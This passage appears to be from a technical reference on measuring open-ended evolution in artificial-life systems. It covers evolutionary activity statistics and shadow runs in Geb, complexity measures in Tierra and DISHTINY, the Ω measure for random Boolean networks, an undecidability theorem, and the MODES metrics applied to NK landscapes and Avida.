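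Geb showed the pattern that identifies class 3b. Total and mean activity climbed steeply in Geb and much more slowly in the shadow. New activity was positive in Geb but appeared only briefly and occasionally in the shadow, and diversity levelled off as expected.

Three of the 20 runs failed. In two, the population fell almost to extinction and lost its adaptations. In the third, a mutation spread through the only species, making agents turn and kill but never mate or move forward. Channon blamed all three failures on the small population, and showed that a few agents from any other run quickly displaced the defective ones in the third run.

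### One gene that never changes

Channon then criticised his own result. One objection was that, when diversity is bounded, a single component that survives forever is enough to make mean activity unbounded.

Take a system that always has five genes. One is so essential that any change to it is fatal. The other four take turns: every 20 steps the oldest of them dies at age 80 and a new one arrives. Just before each replacement their ages are 20, 40, 60 and 80, which add up to 200. If the essential gene has age $t$, the mean is

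$$\bar{A}_{\text{cum}}(t)=\frac{t+200}{5}$$

This is 240 at step 1,000 and 200,040 at step 1,000,000. A window from 50 to 70 always contains at least one gene, so new activity is also positive. If the four short-lived genes also last longer than chance would allow, the system is in 3b, even though it only ever replaces four genes while a fifth stays the same.

The essential gene persists through purifying selection, which removes harmful variants of a gene that already works. Subtracting a shadow doesn't help, because this gene does owe its survival to selection.

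To address this, Channon used the median age. In the example, the median is 60 just before every replacement, however long the run, so the system drops to class 2. But this only works if the frozen genes are a minority. If three of the five genes never change, the median is the age of one of those three and rises by one per step forever, so the system still passes the test.

In any system in 3b, new genes keep proving adaptive at a steady rate, but the number of genes present is limited, so nearly all the new ones must eventually disappear. The median can keep growing only if old genes repeatedly make up half or more of those present. The system therefore has an ageing core of genes and a changing margin. Channon compares the core to the genes that humans share with flies and plants. The comparison is fair, but as with Echo, the statistics cannot show whether the changes in the margin are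 interesting.

Channon applied the median to the 2001 runs and found that it grew in both Geb and the shadow. The difference between them appeared bounded, so Geb did not clearly pass on this stricter statistic. He trusted this negative result no more than the positive ones, because he had also lost confidence in the shadow.

### Repairing the shadow

He worried that the shadow drifts. After millions of steps, Geb's population consists of closely related genotypes that work, and a mutation in one good gene has a fair chance of producing another. The shadow's population has no such structure, so its losses no longer indicate what Geb's population would lose by chance.

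Channon (2003), in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, introduced a repaired method. After every recording the program resets the shadow to an exact copy of Geb, history included, and the shadow then evolves under random selection until the next recording. The subtraction now takes place gene by gene:

$$a_i^N(t)=\sum_{\tau\le t}\left(\Delta_i^R(\tau)-\Delta_i^S(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i^R$ is 1 if gene $i$ is present in the real run and 0 if not, and $\Delta_i^S$ is the same for the shadow. A gene has zero activity while it is absent from the real run. Suppose a gene survives ten intervals in Geb but is lost from the shadow in three of them. Its normalised activity is 3, the number of intervals in which it survived with selection but not by chance alone. If a gene is lost from Geb but survives in the shadow, its count falls by one, which matters if the gene later returns.

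The method also provides a threshold for new activity. A gene that makes no difference to survival fares the same on average in Geb and the shadow, so its count is equally likely to drift above or below zero. The most negative count in a run therefore shows how far a count can drift by chance in either direction. No count in any run fell as low as −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30. A gene counts as new only once, when its count first reaches 30.

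In a fresh set of 20 runs, Channon found that the typical run had a growing normalised median and positive new activity, which again put Geb in class 3b. Five of the 20 runs failed this time, three through near-extinction and two because the only remaining species stopped reproducing. He again attributed the failures to the small population. That is plausible, but it means the claim covers only runs in which Geb survives.

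The repaired test has withstood one deliberate attempt to fool it. Channon reports that in 2005 Stout and Spector tried to reach class 3 with systems that nobody would consider lifelike, and failed. With simple fitness functions, they found a trade-off in which systems that kept innovating did not keep their innovations. They credited the gene-by-gene subtraction with cancelling false positives caused by a drifting shadow.

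In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the repaired method to the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents on a grid eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. Each component was a single trait value, such as a speed of 3. Over two million steps, raw total activity appeared to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After the subtraction, in all 20 runs, total and median activity declined below zero and new activity was almost always zero. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye and think that counting individuals or species as components might give a different answer. Their negative result is still more informative than the eight rising curves, which would have looked like progress without the subtraction.

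### Whether Geb's complexity grows with its world

The ceiling on Geb's diversity comes from two settings, the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon raised both to see whether the ceiling would rise, a test that participants at York had recommended for systems in general. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in growing its network, and recorded the highest value in the population. He did 20 runs for each of the 16 combinations of world length (10, 20, 40 or 80) and neuron limit (20, 40, 80 or 160).

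Maximum complexity levelled off when only one setting was raised, but kept growing when both were raised together. That growth was only logarithmic, with each doubling of both settings adding about the same amount. Ten more doublings would therefore add only ten such increases, but would require about a thousand times as many neurons per agent and a million times as many squares. Channon concedes that reaching complexity comparable to nature's will almost certainly require faster growth.

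He also argues that chance does not explain the result. A higher neuron limit might let useless genes accumulate, and a larger population might contain a higher maximum simply because it is a larger sample, but neither change alone produced lasting growth. The two effects could still produce it together. The largest of many random values often grows with the logarithm of their number, and a neuron limit could hide that growth until it was raised too. Runs with the same population sizes and neuron limits but random selection would distinguish this chance effect from adaptation.

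Based on these results, Channon moved Geb from 3b to 3c. The new classification uses "unbounded" in a different sense from the 1998 definition, which applies to one system over time. The 2019 experiment compares systems of different sizes, each with its own upper limit, so any single Geb world is still in 3b.

### Applying the test to culture

Borg and colleagues consider the 1998 test the best available way to detect unbounded evolution, though researchers rarely use it. They want to refine it for human culture, because its statistics don't show how new traits arise. They distinguish "tall" evolution, in which each innovation builds on the last, from "wide" evolution, which adds separate traditions. Recombination can join these traditions.

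Two villages could each adopt four fishing methods in the same four years and keep using them all. One village begins by hitting fish with rocks, then throws the rocks, then ties them to fibres, and finally joins the fibres into a net. The other uses rocks, sticks, tidal pools and plant poison, which don't build on one another. Because the dates are identical, the two villages have the same diversity, new activity and mean activity. Telling them apart requires knowing which method came from which, and the activity statistics don't include that information. It is available for some parts of culture, such as patents, whose family trees researchers have reconstructed.

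Borg and colleagues also suspect that the test needs work before it can handle a transition from bounded to unbounded evolution, which they believe human culture has undergone. Their description of mean activity would make the test worse, because it divides the number of traits observed so far by the number that exist now instead of taking the average age. By that formula, a culture of 100 fads that replaces every fad each year scores 10 after ten years and 1,000 after a thousand, although no fad lasts more than a year.

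## Measuring complexity in Tierra, DISHTINY and Boolean networks

Evolutionary activity statistics measure how long components last, but not how much they do. In Echo, an agent with one extra copy of a letter counted as much as an agent with a new way of life would have. A complexity measure might distinguish the two if it can separate a genome that does a lot from one that is merely long or disordered.

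### Why length and randomness mislead

Algorithmic complexity, a measure from the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that produces a string. It rightly gives a low score to a string of 1,000 zeros, which "print 1,000 zeros" describes completely. But it gives the highest scores to noise. A string of 1,000 coin flips scores about 1,000 bits, because there is usually no shorter way to describe the flips than to list them all.

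Mutations accumulate freely in stretches of genome that do nothing, filling them with random symbols. This raises algorithmic complexity without giving the organism any new ability. Hintze's compressed file sizes have the same weakness.

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, avoids the problem by asking how many other strings would have meant the same thing:

$$C(x)=\lim_{s\to\infty}\left[s\log_2 N-\log_2\omega(s,x)\right]$$

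Here $N$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and $\omega(s,x)$ is the number of strings of up to about $s$ symbols that are equivalent to $x$. The fewer equivalents a string has, the more complex it is. Random strings are all equivalent to a human reader, who sees them as gibberish, and nearly all strings are random, so a random string has a complexity of zero.

Someone has to decide which strings are equivalent, and a different decision gives a different complexity. Standish accepts this because information always depends on who or what interprets it.

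### Tierra's programs grew longer but not more complex

A program in Tierra is a sequence of instructions, each one of 32 possibilities. Standish treated two programs as equivalent if they behaved identically towards other programs. He tested the programs from a long run against one another in pairs, using a simulator almost 1,000 times faster than Tierra, and sorted them into 26 types.

Suppose 60 of a program's 80 instructions must stay as they are and the other 20 can be anything. The program has $32^{20}$ equivalents among the $32^{80}$ programs of that length, so its complexity is 60 instructions, or 300 bits. Real programs are harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which instructions matter. Only one random program in $32^{60}$ would be equivalent to this one, so random sampling would almost certainly find none, and $32^{20}$ equivalents are too many to check one by one.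 Standish therefore searched outwards from each program, usually up to two mutations away. He sampled at random where most changes were harmless and checked changes individually where few were.

He also tried a much faster estimate, which counts the positions where at least one single change alters behaviour. The MODES toolbox counts informative sites in a similar way. The single-change count took about three hours of processor time, compared with nearly eight years for the full estimate. It was lower than the full estimate for all 26 types, and the largest gap was for a program that scored 27 instead of 43. Backup instructions probably explain much of the difference, because if a program can lose either of two instructions but not both, a test of single changes may count neither.

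In the run that Standish measured, programs received processor time in proportion to their length, so that long programs were not at a disadvantage. Program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion executed instructions, but Standish saw no sign of increasing complexity over the whole run of six billion.

His figures suggest that complexity declined. The 80-instruction program from the start of the run had a complexity of about 70 instructions. The nine types that first appeared after a billion executed instructions all had complexities between 26 and 44. One of them was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only 34.

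This was a single run, and Standish did not consider it especially long. He thought complexity might take more time to build up in the unused parts of the genomes. His definition of behaviour also covers only encounters between two programs, although some programs in Tierra cooperate to exploit a third. He argued that such programs still show distinctive behaviour in pairs. Even with these limitations, length was clearly a misleading measure of complexity in this run. In Avida, a relative of Tierra, Adami's group found that complexity grew after they rewarded programs for arithmetic.

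### Digital bodies in DISHTINY

Standish measured only complexity. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) measures complexity, novelty and adaptation to see whether they rise together.

DISHTINY is a grid of 120 by 120 squares, each with room for one cell. Cells collect a resource and spend it to place copies of themselves in neighbouring squares. A new cell either joins its parent's group or founds a new one, so a group of related cells can grow like a body. Each cell collects more resource as its group grows, up to 12 cells. In larger groups, the cells' stockpiles decay, and the decay rate rises exponentially with group size. After 8,192 time steps, the simulation breaks a group up into single cells. Four virtual processors control each cell, one for each neighbour, all running the same genome. Cells can also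 send messages, share resource and destroy themselves.

Moreno and colleagues evolved 40 populations for 101 rounds of three hours each, and chose one to study because its bodies had a distinctive asymmetrical shape. A penalty on any lineage that made up more than half the population kept two unrelated strains alive. The researchers followed one strain and sampled its most common genome at the end of each round.

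They measured novelty by eye, watching videos of each genome growing alone and sorting the results into ten body forms. The first forms were single cells and very small groups. Groups of hundreds of cells appeared in round 2, compact groups of 10 to 15 cells in round 14, and horizontal bars in round 15. Round 45 produced bars that grew sideways first and then, at a set time, upwards.

To test for adaptation, the researchers ran 20 contests between each genome and the population from the previous round. They counted 18 or more wins as a gain in fitness and two or fewer as a loss. They then repeated the contests with the second strain present, using that strain's population from the previous round in one set and from the current round in another.

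Moreno and colleagues measured complexity in DISHTINY in two ways. First, they disabled instructions one at a time and counted how many of these changes affected fitness in a contest with the original genome. Second, they measured interface complexity, which is the number of sensors, outputs and messages that cells use to their advantage. To test whether cells used a sensor, they gave each processor a reading meant for another and checked whether fitness fell. Switching the sensor off would be a poor test, because it can harm a cell that gets no information from the sensor. For example, if a cell divides only when a sensor reads above zero, and the reading is always above zero, switching the sensor off stops the cell from dividing.

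### Where novelty, complexity and adaptation came apart

The table shows four of the new body forms. The last column combines the contests with and without the second strain.

| New body form | Round | Instructions that affect fitness | Interface complexity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact groups | 14 | Rose from 25 to 43 | Rose slightly, to 6 | Gain in some contests |
| Horizontal bars | 15 | 31 | 17 | Gain in all |
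| Bars with later upward growth | 45 | Rose from 39 to 42 | Little change overall | Gain in all |
| Small irregular groups | About 75 | Fell from over 30 to under 10 | Not reported for this change | Gain in all for a specimen from round 77 |

The two complexity measures give opposite rankings for rounds 14 and 15. The bars had nearly three times the interface complexity of the compact groups, but 12 fewer instructions that affected fitness. A family tree reconstructed from the genomes suggests that the bars did not descend from the compact groups, so the two forms probably arose through separate changes, each of which raised mainly one kind of complexity.

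Novelty did not always bring adaptation. The groups of hundreds of cells in round 2 were a new form, but they lost in every kind of contest. Complexity also increased without novelty. The number of instructions that affected fitness rose from 11 to 27 in round 12, and from 27 to 46 between rounds 16 and 36, but no new body form appeared in either case.

Genome length was again a poor measure of complexity. Genomes grew from 100 instructions to about 800 by round 40 and about 1,500 in round 93, while the number of instructions that affected fitness peaked at 48 near round 39.

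Even adaptation was unsteady. Of 100 genomes, 57 were fitter than the previous population, 23 were about equal and 20 were less fit. Whole populations also lost fitness in 16 rounds, so unlucky choices of genome don't explain all the losses. In four of those rounds, the new population lost when it competed alone with the old one but won when the second strain was present. It had adapted to its neighbours, so testing it without them made the adaptation look like a loss of fitness. In three other rounds, the new population lost under all conditions, and Moreno and colleagues could not say why.

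This is a single population chosen for its appearance, so it can't show how often the three properties diverge. The late fall in complexity is also uncertain. Every contest lasted ten minutes of computer time, and later genomes ran more slowly, so later contests covered fewer time steps and were less likely to detect small effects. This slowdown doesn't explain the disagreement between rounds 14 and 15, which were too close together for the speed to have changed much.

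Any measure that removes one instruction at a time can miss small effects. In *Studying Complexity, Novelty, and Adaptation via Digital Multicellularity Evolution Experiments*, Moreno describes "cryptic" sites, which either contribute too little to detect individually or back one another up. If 100 instructions each add a tenth of the smallest detectable effect, removing them one at a time detects none of them, although together they may decide whether the organism survives. Moreno proposes three ways to estimate the number of such sites in a genome. They worked well on simple artificial genomes whose true effects he had set, which is encouraging, but those genomes are much easier to measure than genomes from a world like DISHTINY.

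### Attractors in random Boolean networks

Disabling instructions requires a genome and a way to test fitness, but a measure called Ω (omega) needs only the sequence of states a system passes through. Amahury López-Díaz and colleagues introduced Ω in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*.

A Boolean network is a set of nodes that are each on or off. At every step, each node's fixed rule sets its next state based on the states of certain other nodes. In a random Boolean network, chance determines the connections and the rules. Biologists use such networks as simple models of genes that switch one another on and off.

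Suppose a Boolean network has two nodes, A and B. At each step, A copies B's last value, and B takes the opposite of A's last value. Starting with both off, the network goes through 00, 01, 11 and 10, then returns to 00 and repeats. A repeating set of states like this is called an attractor, and this one has a cycle length of 4. A network of $N$ nodes has only $2^N$ states, so with fixed rules it must eventually repeat. In models of genes, researchers often interpret each attractor as a cell type.

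Suppose a network visits $m$ attractors in $T$ steps, and spends $d_j$ steps in attractor $j$, which has cycle length $k_j$. Then

$$\Omega(T)=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j k_j$$

In a run of 100 steps, say a network spends 20 steps in a cycle of length 2, 50 in a cycle of length 5 and 20 in a single unchanging state, which counts as a cycle of length 1. The other 10 steps are transitions. The sum is $40+250+20=310$, so Ω is $310/10{,}000=0.031$.

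López-Díaz and colleagues intend Ω to reward systems that keep finding new attractors and stay in them for a while. A system that jumps to a new random state at every step scores only $1/T$. But a network that spends 90 of the 100 steps in the cycle of length 5 scores $450/10{,}000=0.045$, more than the network that found three attractors. Ω is the average cycle length over all $T$ steps, with transitions counted as zero, divided by $T$. It therefore ranks runs of equal length by this average, regardless of how many attractors they visited.

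A longer run does not solve this. No cycle can be longer than $2^N$, so Ω can never exceed $2^N/T$, and every network's score shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, whether or not the network is stuck in one attractor. López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present Ω as a measure of finite runs only.

The published procedure for finding cycles adds another distortion. When a state recurs after the network has passed through a new one, the procedure sets the cycle length to the time since the recurring state first appeared. Suppose a network stays in one unchanging state for 400 steps, passes through a new state to a second unchanging state for another 400, and then returns through another new state to the first for the last 200. Both attractors have length 1, so the formula gives about 0.001, but the procedure records a cycle of length 800 for the last 200 steps, which gives about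 0.16.

### What the Ω experiments showed

López-Díaz and colleagues compared ordinary Boolean networks with five modified kinds. Each network had 100 nodes and ran for a million steps, with 1,000 networks at each of 18 levels of connectivity. The first modified kind occasionally switched between several sets of rules, and the second flipped the outputs of its rules at random. The third had gates that depended on whether any, or all, of a chosen group of nodes were on. The fourth allowed contradictory rule entries. The fifth allowed undecided entries, which were resolved at random, and pairs of linked nodes.

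Ordinary networks and networks with random flips scored close to zero. With regular wiring and all nodes updating together, rule-switching scored highest at low to medium connectivity and the gates at high connectivity. With uneven wiring and random subsets of nodes updating at each step, rule-switching's scores fell sharply, while the gates still did best at high connectivity. These results compare the modifications, each at the settings that gave it the highest overall Ω. Some high scores may reflect returns to old states, which the procedure wrongly counts as long cycles.

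A high Ω is not evidence of adaptation. The networks in these experiments did not reproduce or compete, so selection cannot have produced any of their attractors. López-Díaz and colleagues note that Ω cannot show whether a recurring state is adaptive, and suggest combining it with a measure of fitness. In their other tests, two simple cellular automata (grids of on-off squares that follow a fixed rule) scored highly because their arithmetic returns them to exactly the same state after a long time. Models of real gene networks, which natural selection shaped, scored close to the minimum.

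### A theorem about undecidability

López-Díaz and colleagues chose these modifications partly because of a theoretical link between open-endedness and undecidability. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every case correctly in a finite time. The classic undecidable problem is whether a given computer program will ever halt. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, proved that a strong form of open-endedness requires something undecidable. Their theorem depends on four definitions:

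- **The system** is deterministic and follows a rule that a computer can calculate. Each state contains all the information needed to compute the next. Unless the system goes round in a cycle, it has infinitely many possible states.
- **An adapted state** contains enough information about the environment that a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can compute the environment from it. The system must reach such states infinitely often, though it may lose its adaptation in between.
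- **Complexity** is low for both regular and random strings. One of the three measures used, sophistication, splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a general pattern and leftover detail, and counts only the length of the pattern. Coin flips have almost no pattern, so they score low.
- **Strong open-endedness** means that complexity keeps reaching new heights and never falls back far. Without the second condition, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would qualify under algorithmic complexity, since its numbers keep getting longer.

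The theorem states that if the adapted states of such a system show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can compute the times at which they occur. A corollary is that no algorithm can list any infinite subset of those times.

The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that an algorithm can compute the time of the $i$-th adapted state for any $i$. Combined with the system's rule, this algorithm would form one fixed program that turns $i$ into the $i$-th adapted state. Many values of $i$ are random, in the sense that they have no description much shorter than themselves. For those values, all the pattern in the state comes from the fixed program, and $i$ adds only noise. The state's sophistication therefore can't exceed the length of the fixed program by more than a term that grows like $\log\log i$, which is only about 10 even for $i=2^{1000}$. There are infinitely many random values of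 $i$, so complexity keeps falling back to nearly the same low level, and decidability in this sense limits stable growth.

Strong open-endedness thus requires undecidability, but adding undecidable behaviour to a system need not make it open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to every suitable measure of complexity. They also mention a possible counterexample, a known method for generating strings that take a long time to compute.

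Probably no program that a computer can run meets the theorem's conditions. If the environment is computable too, a computer can try every program of up to $\epsilon$ bits on every state, giving each a little more time in turn, and record each success. This search would eventually find every adapted state, which the corollary rules out for a strongly open-ended system. A runnable system with a computable environment therefore can't be strongly open-ended. The one example that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give adapts a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and requires a solution to the halting problem, so no computer can run it.

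The theorem also has very little bearing on a finite run. Any finite list of times is computable, because a program can contain the list. Real computers have finite memory, which breaks the assumption of infinitely many states, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues leave finite systems to other work. An operator also could not check whether a run meets the definition of strong open-endedness, since no algorithm computes these complexity measures exactly.

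The theorem does not rule out an operator predicting a simulation a million steps ahead by running a copy. This works even for most simulations that use chance, because their random numbers come from a deterministic generator, and a copy with the same starting value will produce the same numbers. Running the copy may take too long or cost too much, but the theorem does not address these practical limits.

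## The MODES toolbox on NK landscapes and Avida

To apply activity statistics to a new system, researchers must choose its components and build a neutral shadow. The shadow is hard to build when agents fight, trade and mate, because researchers must find every event in which selection acts. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) looked for measures that researchers could easily add to most systems and compare between systems. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems.

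Dolson and colleagues also prefer a continuum to classes. They cite Maley's toy models as evidence that a system can reach the top class too easily, and they think most attempts to sort systems into open-ended and not open-ended are unproductive. With a continuum, a researcher who doubles a system's mutation rate, for example, should be able to find out which hallmarks strengthen and which weaken.

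The toolbox's four metrics measure change, novelty, complexity and ecology. They follow the dependence between hallmarks that Dolson described at York. A major transition would usually need complex and diverse ancestors. MODES has no metric for major transitions, and the team invited others to contribute one.

### The persistence filter

New mutants appear constantly in any evolving population, and most of them soon die out. All four metrics therefore ignore genotypes whose descendants do not last. The procedure has four steps:

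1. At generation $A$, give every individual its own label.
2. For the next $t$ generations, let every child inherit its parent's label.
3. At generation $A+t$, note which labels still exist.
4. Go back to the individuals that received those labels at generation $A$. Their genotypes are the persistent genotypes of that generation.

This needs only a record of ancestry, which is easy to keep in a simulation, but the metrics for generation $A$ cannot be calculated until $t$ generations later.

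The filter follows lineages, whereas the counters in Echo followed genotypes and reset to zero after every mutation. A genotype can therefore pass the filter even if all its living descendants have since mutated into something better. This probably makes the filter more suitable for the arms races that troubled Maley, in which a good genotype may not last long but can leave descendants that do.

### Informative sites

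Two persistent genotypes may differ only at sites that do nothing. To avoid counting them as two components, Dolson and colleagues recommend testing every site in the genome by removing its symbol, or replacing it with one that has no effect, and measuring fitness again. They count a site as informative only if this lowers fitness. The component is then the sequence of informative sites rather than the whole genome.

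In Avida, "The MODES Toolbox" replaces instructions instead of removing them, because the number of instructions between two others can be meaningful. In systems without a fitness score, the average number of offspring over a lifetime can take its place. This step is optional, but it makes the other metrics less noisy and provides the data for the complexity metric.

Testing one site at a time misses backup instructions, as it probably did in Tierra, so a fragile genome can look more complex than a robust one. If one program performs a task with ten essential instructions and another contains a spare copy of the same ten, the first has ten informative sites and the second has none. Testing pairs of sites would not help with longer backups, and it takes a lot of computation. A genome of 100 instructions has 4,950 pairs of sites, and more than $10^{30}$ combinations of any size.

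### One population through all four metrics

In a hypothetical example, eight programs are alive at generation $A$, each with a genome of five letters. The letters A to E do something useful, while X, Y and Z do nothing. After $t$ more generations, only programs 1, 2, 4 and 7 have living descendants.

| Program | Genome | Informative sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCXY | ABC |
| 2 | ABCYZ | ABC |
| 4 | ABXXZ | AB |
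| 7 | XBCDE | BCDE |

The set of persistent components is $F=\{\text{ABC},\text{AB},\text{BCDE}\}$. Suppose the set at the previous time point was $F'=\{\text{AB},\text{AC}\}$, and ABC had persisted much earlier in the run before disappearing. The set of all previously persistent components is then $S=\{\text{AB},\text{AC},\text{ABC}\}$.

**Change** is the number of components in $F$ that are missing from $F'$. These are ABC and BCDE, so change is 2.

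**Novelty** is the number of components in $F$ that are not in $S$. Only BCDE has never persisted before, so novelty is 1. A run with plenty of change but no novelty is cycling through old components.

**Complexity** is the highest number of informative sites in any persistent component. BCDE has four, so complexity is 4.

**Ecology** measures how many components share the population and how evenly. Its formula is Shannon entropy, where $P(c)$ is the share of component $c$:

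$$\text{ecology}=-\sum_{c\in F}P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

Two of the four surviving programs have ABC, one has AB and one has BCDE, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Ecology is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot2=1.5$ bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify which component a randomly chosen survivor has. Half the time "Is it ABC?" is enough, and otherwise it takes one more question.

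Dolson and colleagues call the ecology metric equivalent to diversity in the activity statistics, but the two can differ considerably. If one component has a 97% share and three others have 1% each, diversity is 4 and ecology is only about 0.24 bits. With four equally common components, diversity would still be 4, but ecology would be 2 bits.

Change and novelty are also poor measures of how fast a lineage is evolving. A lineage that gains ten useful mutations between two time points contributes only one new component, so each metric rises by one, as it would after a single useful mutation. When only one individual passes the filter, neither metric can exceed 1 per time point. Comparisons between systems therefore have to use the same spacing between time points.

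Measuring novelty also requires storing every component that has ever persisted, which can fill a computer's memory in a long run. Dolson and colleagues suggest using a Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes classifies a new item as old but never an old item as new, so measured novelty can be too low but not too high.

### How long to wait

A filter of a few generations removes only clearly harmful mutants. Neutral mutations take much longer to remove, because their lineages disappear only by chance. Channon had in effect used a one-generation filter as an extra check in Geb.

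In a population without selection, lineages die out at random until everyone alive descends from a single individual in the original population. According to coalescence theory, the branch of genetics that deals with common ancestry, this takes $2N$ generations on average if there are $N$ individuals and each has one parent. If the filter is longer than this, usually only one individual passes it, and that individual must be an ancestor of everyone alive. If several pass, something is probably keeping their lineages alive side by side, such as different ecological niches.

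Coalescence times vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to a safe value of $t$. In the standard model of drift, in which every individual gets a random parent from the previous generation, the chance that more than one lineage remains is about 87% after $N$ generations, 39% after $2N$, and 5% after about $4N$. Selection makes coalescence much faster, since the descendants of a fit individual can take over the population within a few generations. Dolson and colleagues therefore expected much shorter filters to work in practice.

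The 1,000 random strings from the beginning of this reference are not under selection, but some would still pass such a filter. With $t=1{,}000$, an average of about 2.4 strings per time point would pass, and nearly all of them would be new. That is far fewer than 1,000 new strings per generation, but it would keep the novelty metric above zero for as long as the program ran. Reducing the strings to their informative sites solves the problem in this case. No bit affects fitness, so every string reduces to the same empty sequence, which can count as new only once.

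Selection affects the filter, which complicates comparisons. If two populations have the same size and the same $t$, more genotypes will pass in the one with weaker selection, so it may appear to be changing more. Dolson and colleagues advise measuring $t$ in generations, keeping it consistent relative to population size, and bearing this effect in mind. The advice is sensible, but a measure designed for comparing systems still depends partly on the strength of selection in each one.

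### Nine versions of an NK landscape

Dolson and colleagues first tried the metrics on NK landscapes, a simple model whose behaviour they could predict. An NK landscape assigns a fitness to every string of $N$ bits. From here on, $N$ is the length of the genome, not the size of the population. Each bit contributes an amount, taken from a random table, that depends on its own value and the values of the next $K$ bits. Flipping one bit alters four contributions when $K=3$ and eleven when $K=10$, so at $K=10$ a mutant's fitness has little to do with its parent's. A higher $K$ also creates more peaks, which are strings that no single flip can improve.

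The baseline had 200 strings of 20 bits, with $K=3$. To produce each offspring, the program picked two strings and copied the fitter one, flipping each bit with probability 0.05. The filter length always equalled the population size. The table lists the eight variants and how they differed from the baseline at the end of the runs. A dash means no clear difference.

| Variant | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
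|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate 0.005 | – | – | – | – |
| Mutation rate 0.1 | Higher | Higher | Lower | – |
| Population of 20 | Higher | – | Lower | – |
| Population of 1,000 | – | – | – | – |
| $K=10$ | – | – | – | – |
| 100 bits, mutation rate 0.01 | – | – | Higher | – |
| Two landscapes, alternating every 500 generations | – | – | – | – |
| Fitness sharing: similar strings reduce one another's fitness | Higher | – | – | Higher |

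The baseline stagnated, as such models usually do. By the end, change was close to zero and all but one run had stopped producing novelty. When the landscape alternated, change jumped after each switch and then quickly fell back as the population settled on a new peak.

Complexity rose to the length of the genome and stopped there, at 20 in most variants and at 100 with the longer genome, so the metric can detect a ceiling. On a peak, however, flipping any bit lowers fitness, so every bit is informative. A complexity of 20 therefore shows only that some string had reached a peak, whether low or high.

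Fitness sharing was the only variant with more than one way to succeed, because it gave rare strings an advantage. It was also the only one that raised ecology, by 0.91 baseline standard deviations. It raised change but not novelty, so the populations were probably returning to strings they had already found.

Novelty declined over time at every mutation rate. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to the population exploring the available strings, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the 100-bit variant was not reliably producing novelty at the end either. It has about $10^{30}$ strings, far more than any run could visit. Its populations had probably become stuck on fitness peaks.

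The variant with the highest mutation rate was the only one that still produced novelty reliably. It also had the lowest complexity relative to the baseline, because mutation kept pushing strings off their fitness peaks. According to Dolson and colleagues, so many mutations allow drift to preserve new lineages for longer than $t$. The best novelty score thus came from lineages that passed the filter through drift. Counting only informative sites did not prevent this, because nearly every bit in an NK landscape affects fitness, so a harmful mutation also produces a new component. Judging by novelty alone would have favored the variant in which selection was least able to retain adaptations. The drop in complexity reveals this problem, which is a good reason to read the metrics together.

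The results also depend on settings other than those that distinguish the eight variants. In the preprint of October 2018, Dolson and colleagues redrew three bits at random in every new string and chose each parent as the fittest of 15 candidates instead of two. With these settings, most variants still produced novelty at the end, including the one with 100 bits and the one with fitness sharing. Fitness sharing also lowered complexity in the preprint. The journal article repeats that fitness sharing raises ecology but lowers complexity, yet its complexity results report lower scores only for high mutation and small populations. A claim such as "longer genomes sustain novelty" therefore applies to a particular combination of mutation and selection.

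### Avida with and without logic tasks

Avida is a much richer system than an NK landscape. Each organism is a program with a circular genome of instructions, and it reproduces by running its own copying code. The child overwrites whatever program occupied its place, so programs that copy themselves slowly tend to disappear. Every run starts with a single handwritten program that copies itself inefficiently and does nothing else.

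Dolson and colleagues compared two environments, one empty and one called Logic 9. In the empty environment, programs could gain an advantage only by copying themselves more efficiently. Logic 9 also gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations, such as AND and NOT. They ran each environment 30 times at each of three population sizes (500, 1,000 and 2,000). Offspring could land anywhere in the world, which speeds up coalescence.

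They also tested the filter in the empty environment. This environment has only one niche, so a perfect filter would let through one genotype at a time, and change would never exceed 1. They tried filters of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 generations at each population size, and a filter of 4,000 in the largest population. When the filter length $t$ equalled the population size, the 95% confidence interval for average change always included 1. Results were much more variable with shorter filters and only slightly less variable with longer ones. They concluded that a $t$ equal to population size is generally adequate.

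That is reasonable for Avida, where selection for fast copying is strong. The rule would be risky in a system with weak selection, where drift alone would usually leave several lineages after that many generations. Even in Avida, change sometimes exceeded 1, so the filter was not perfect.

Change was higher in Logic 9 than in the empty environment. Both environments have only one niche, so a long enough filter would have held change to 1 in either. Dolson and colleagues suggest that in Logic 9 several lineages are more likely to keep pace with one another for a long time. They call the difference an unexpected benefit of a short filter, since it reflects the richer environment. However, a change above 1 can then come from at least three sources (different niches, closely matched lineages, or drift), and the metric alone does not distinguish them.

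Novelty declined gradually in Avida, but more slowly than in the NK landscapes. The novelty and change curves were almost identical, so the populations rarely returned to old genotypes. This agrees with earlier work by Michael Wiser, a member of the team, who found that fitness in Avida keeps increasing. If programs keep improving, an old one has little chance of coming back. The decline in novelty probably reflects a shrinking supply of useful mutations.

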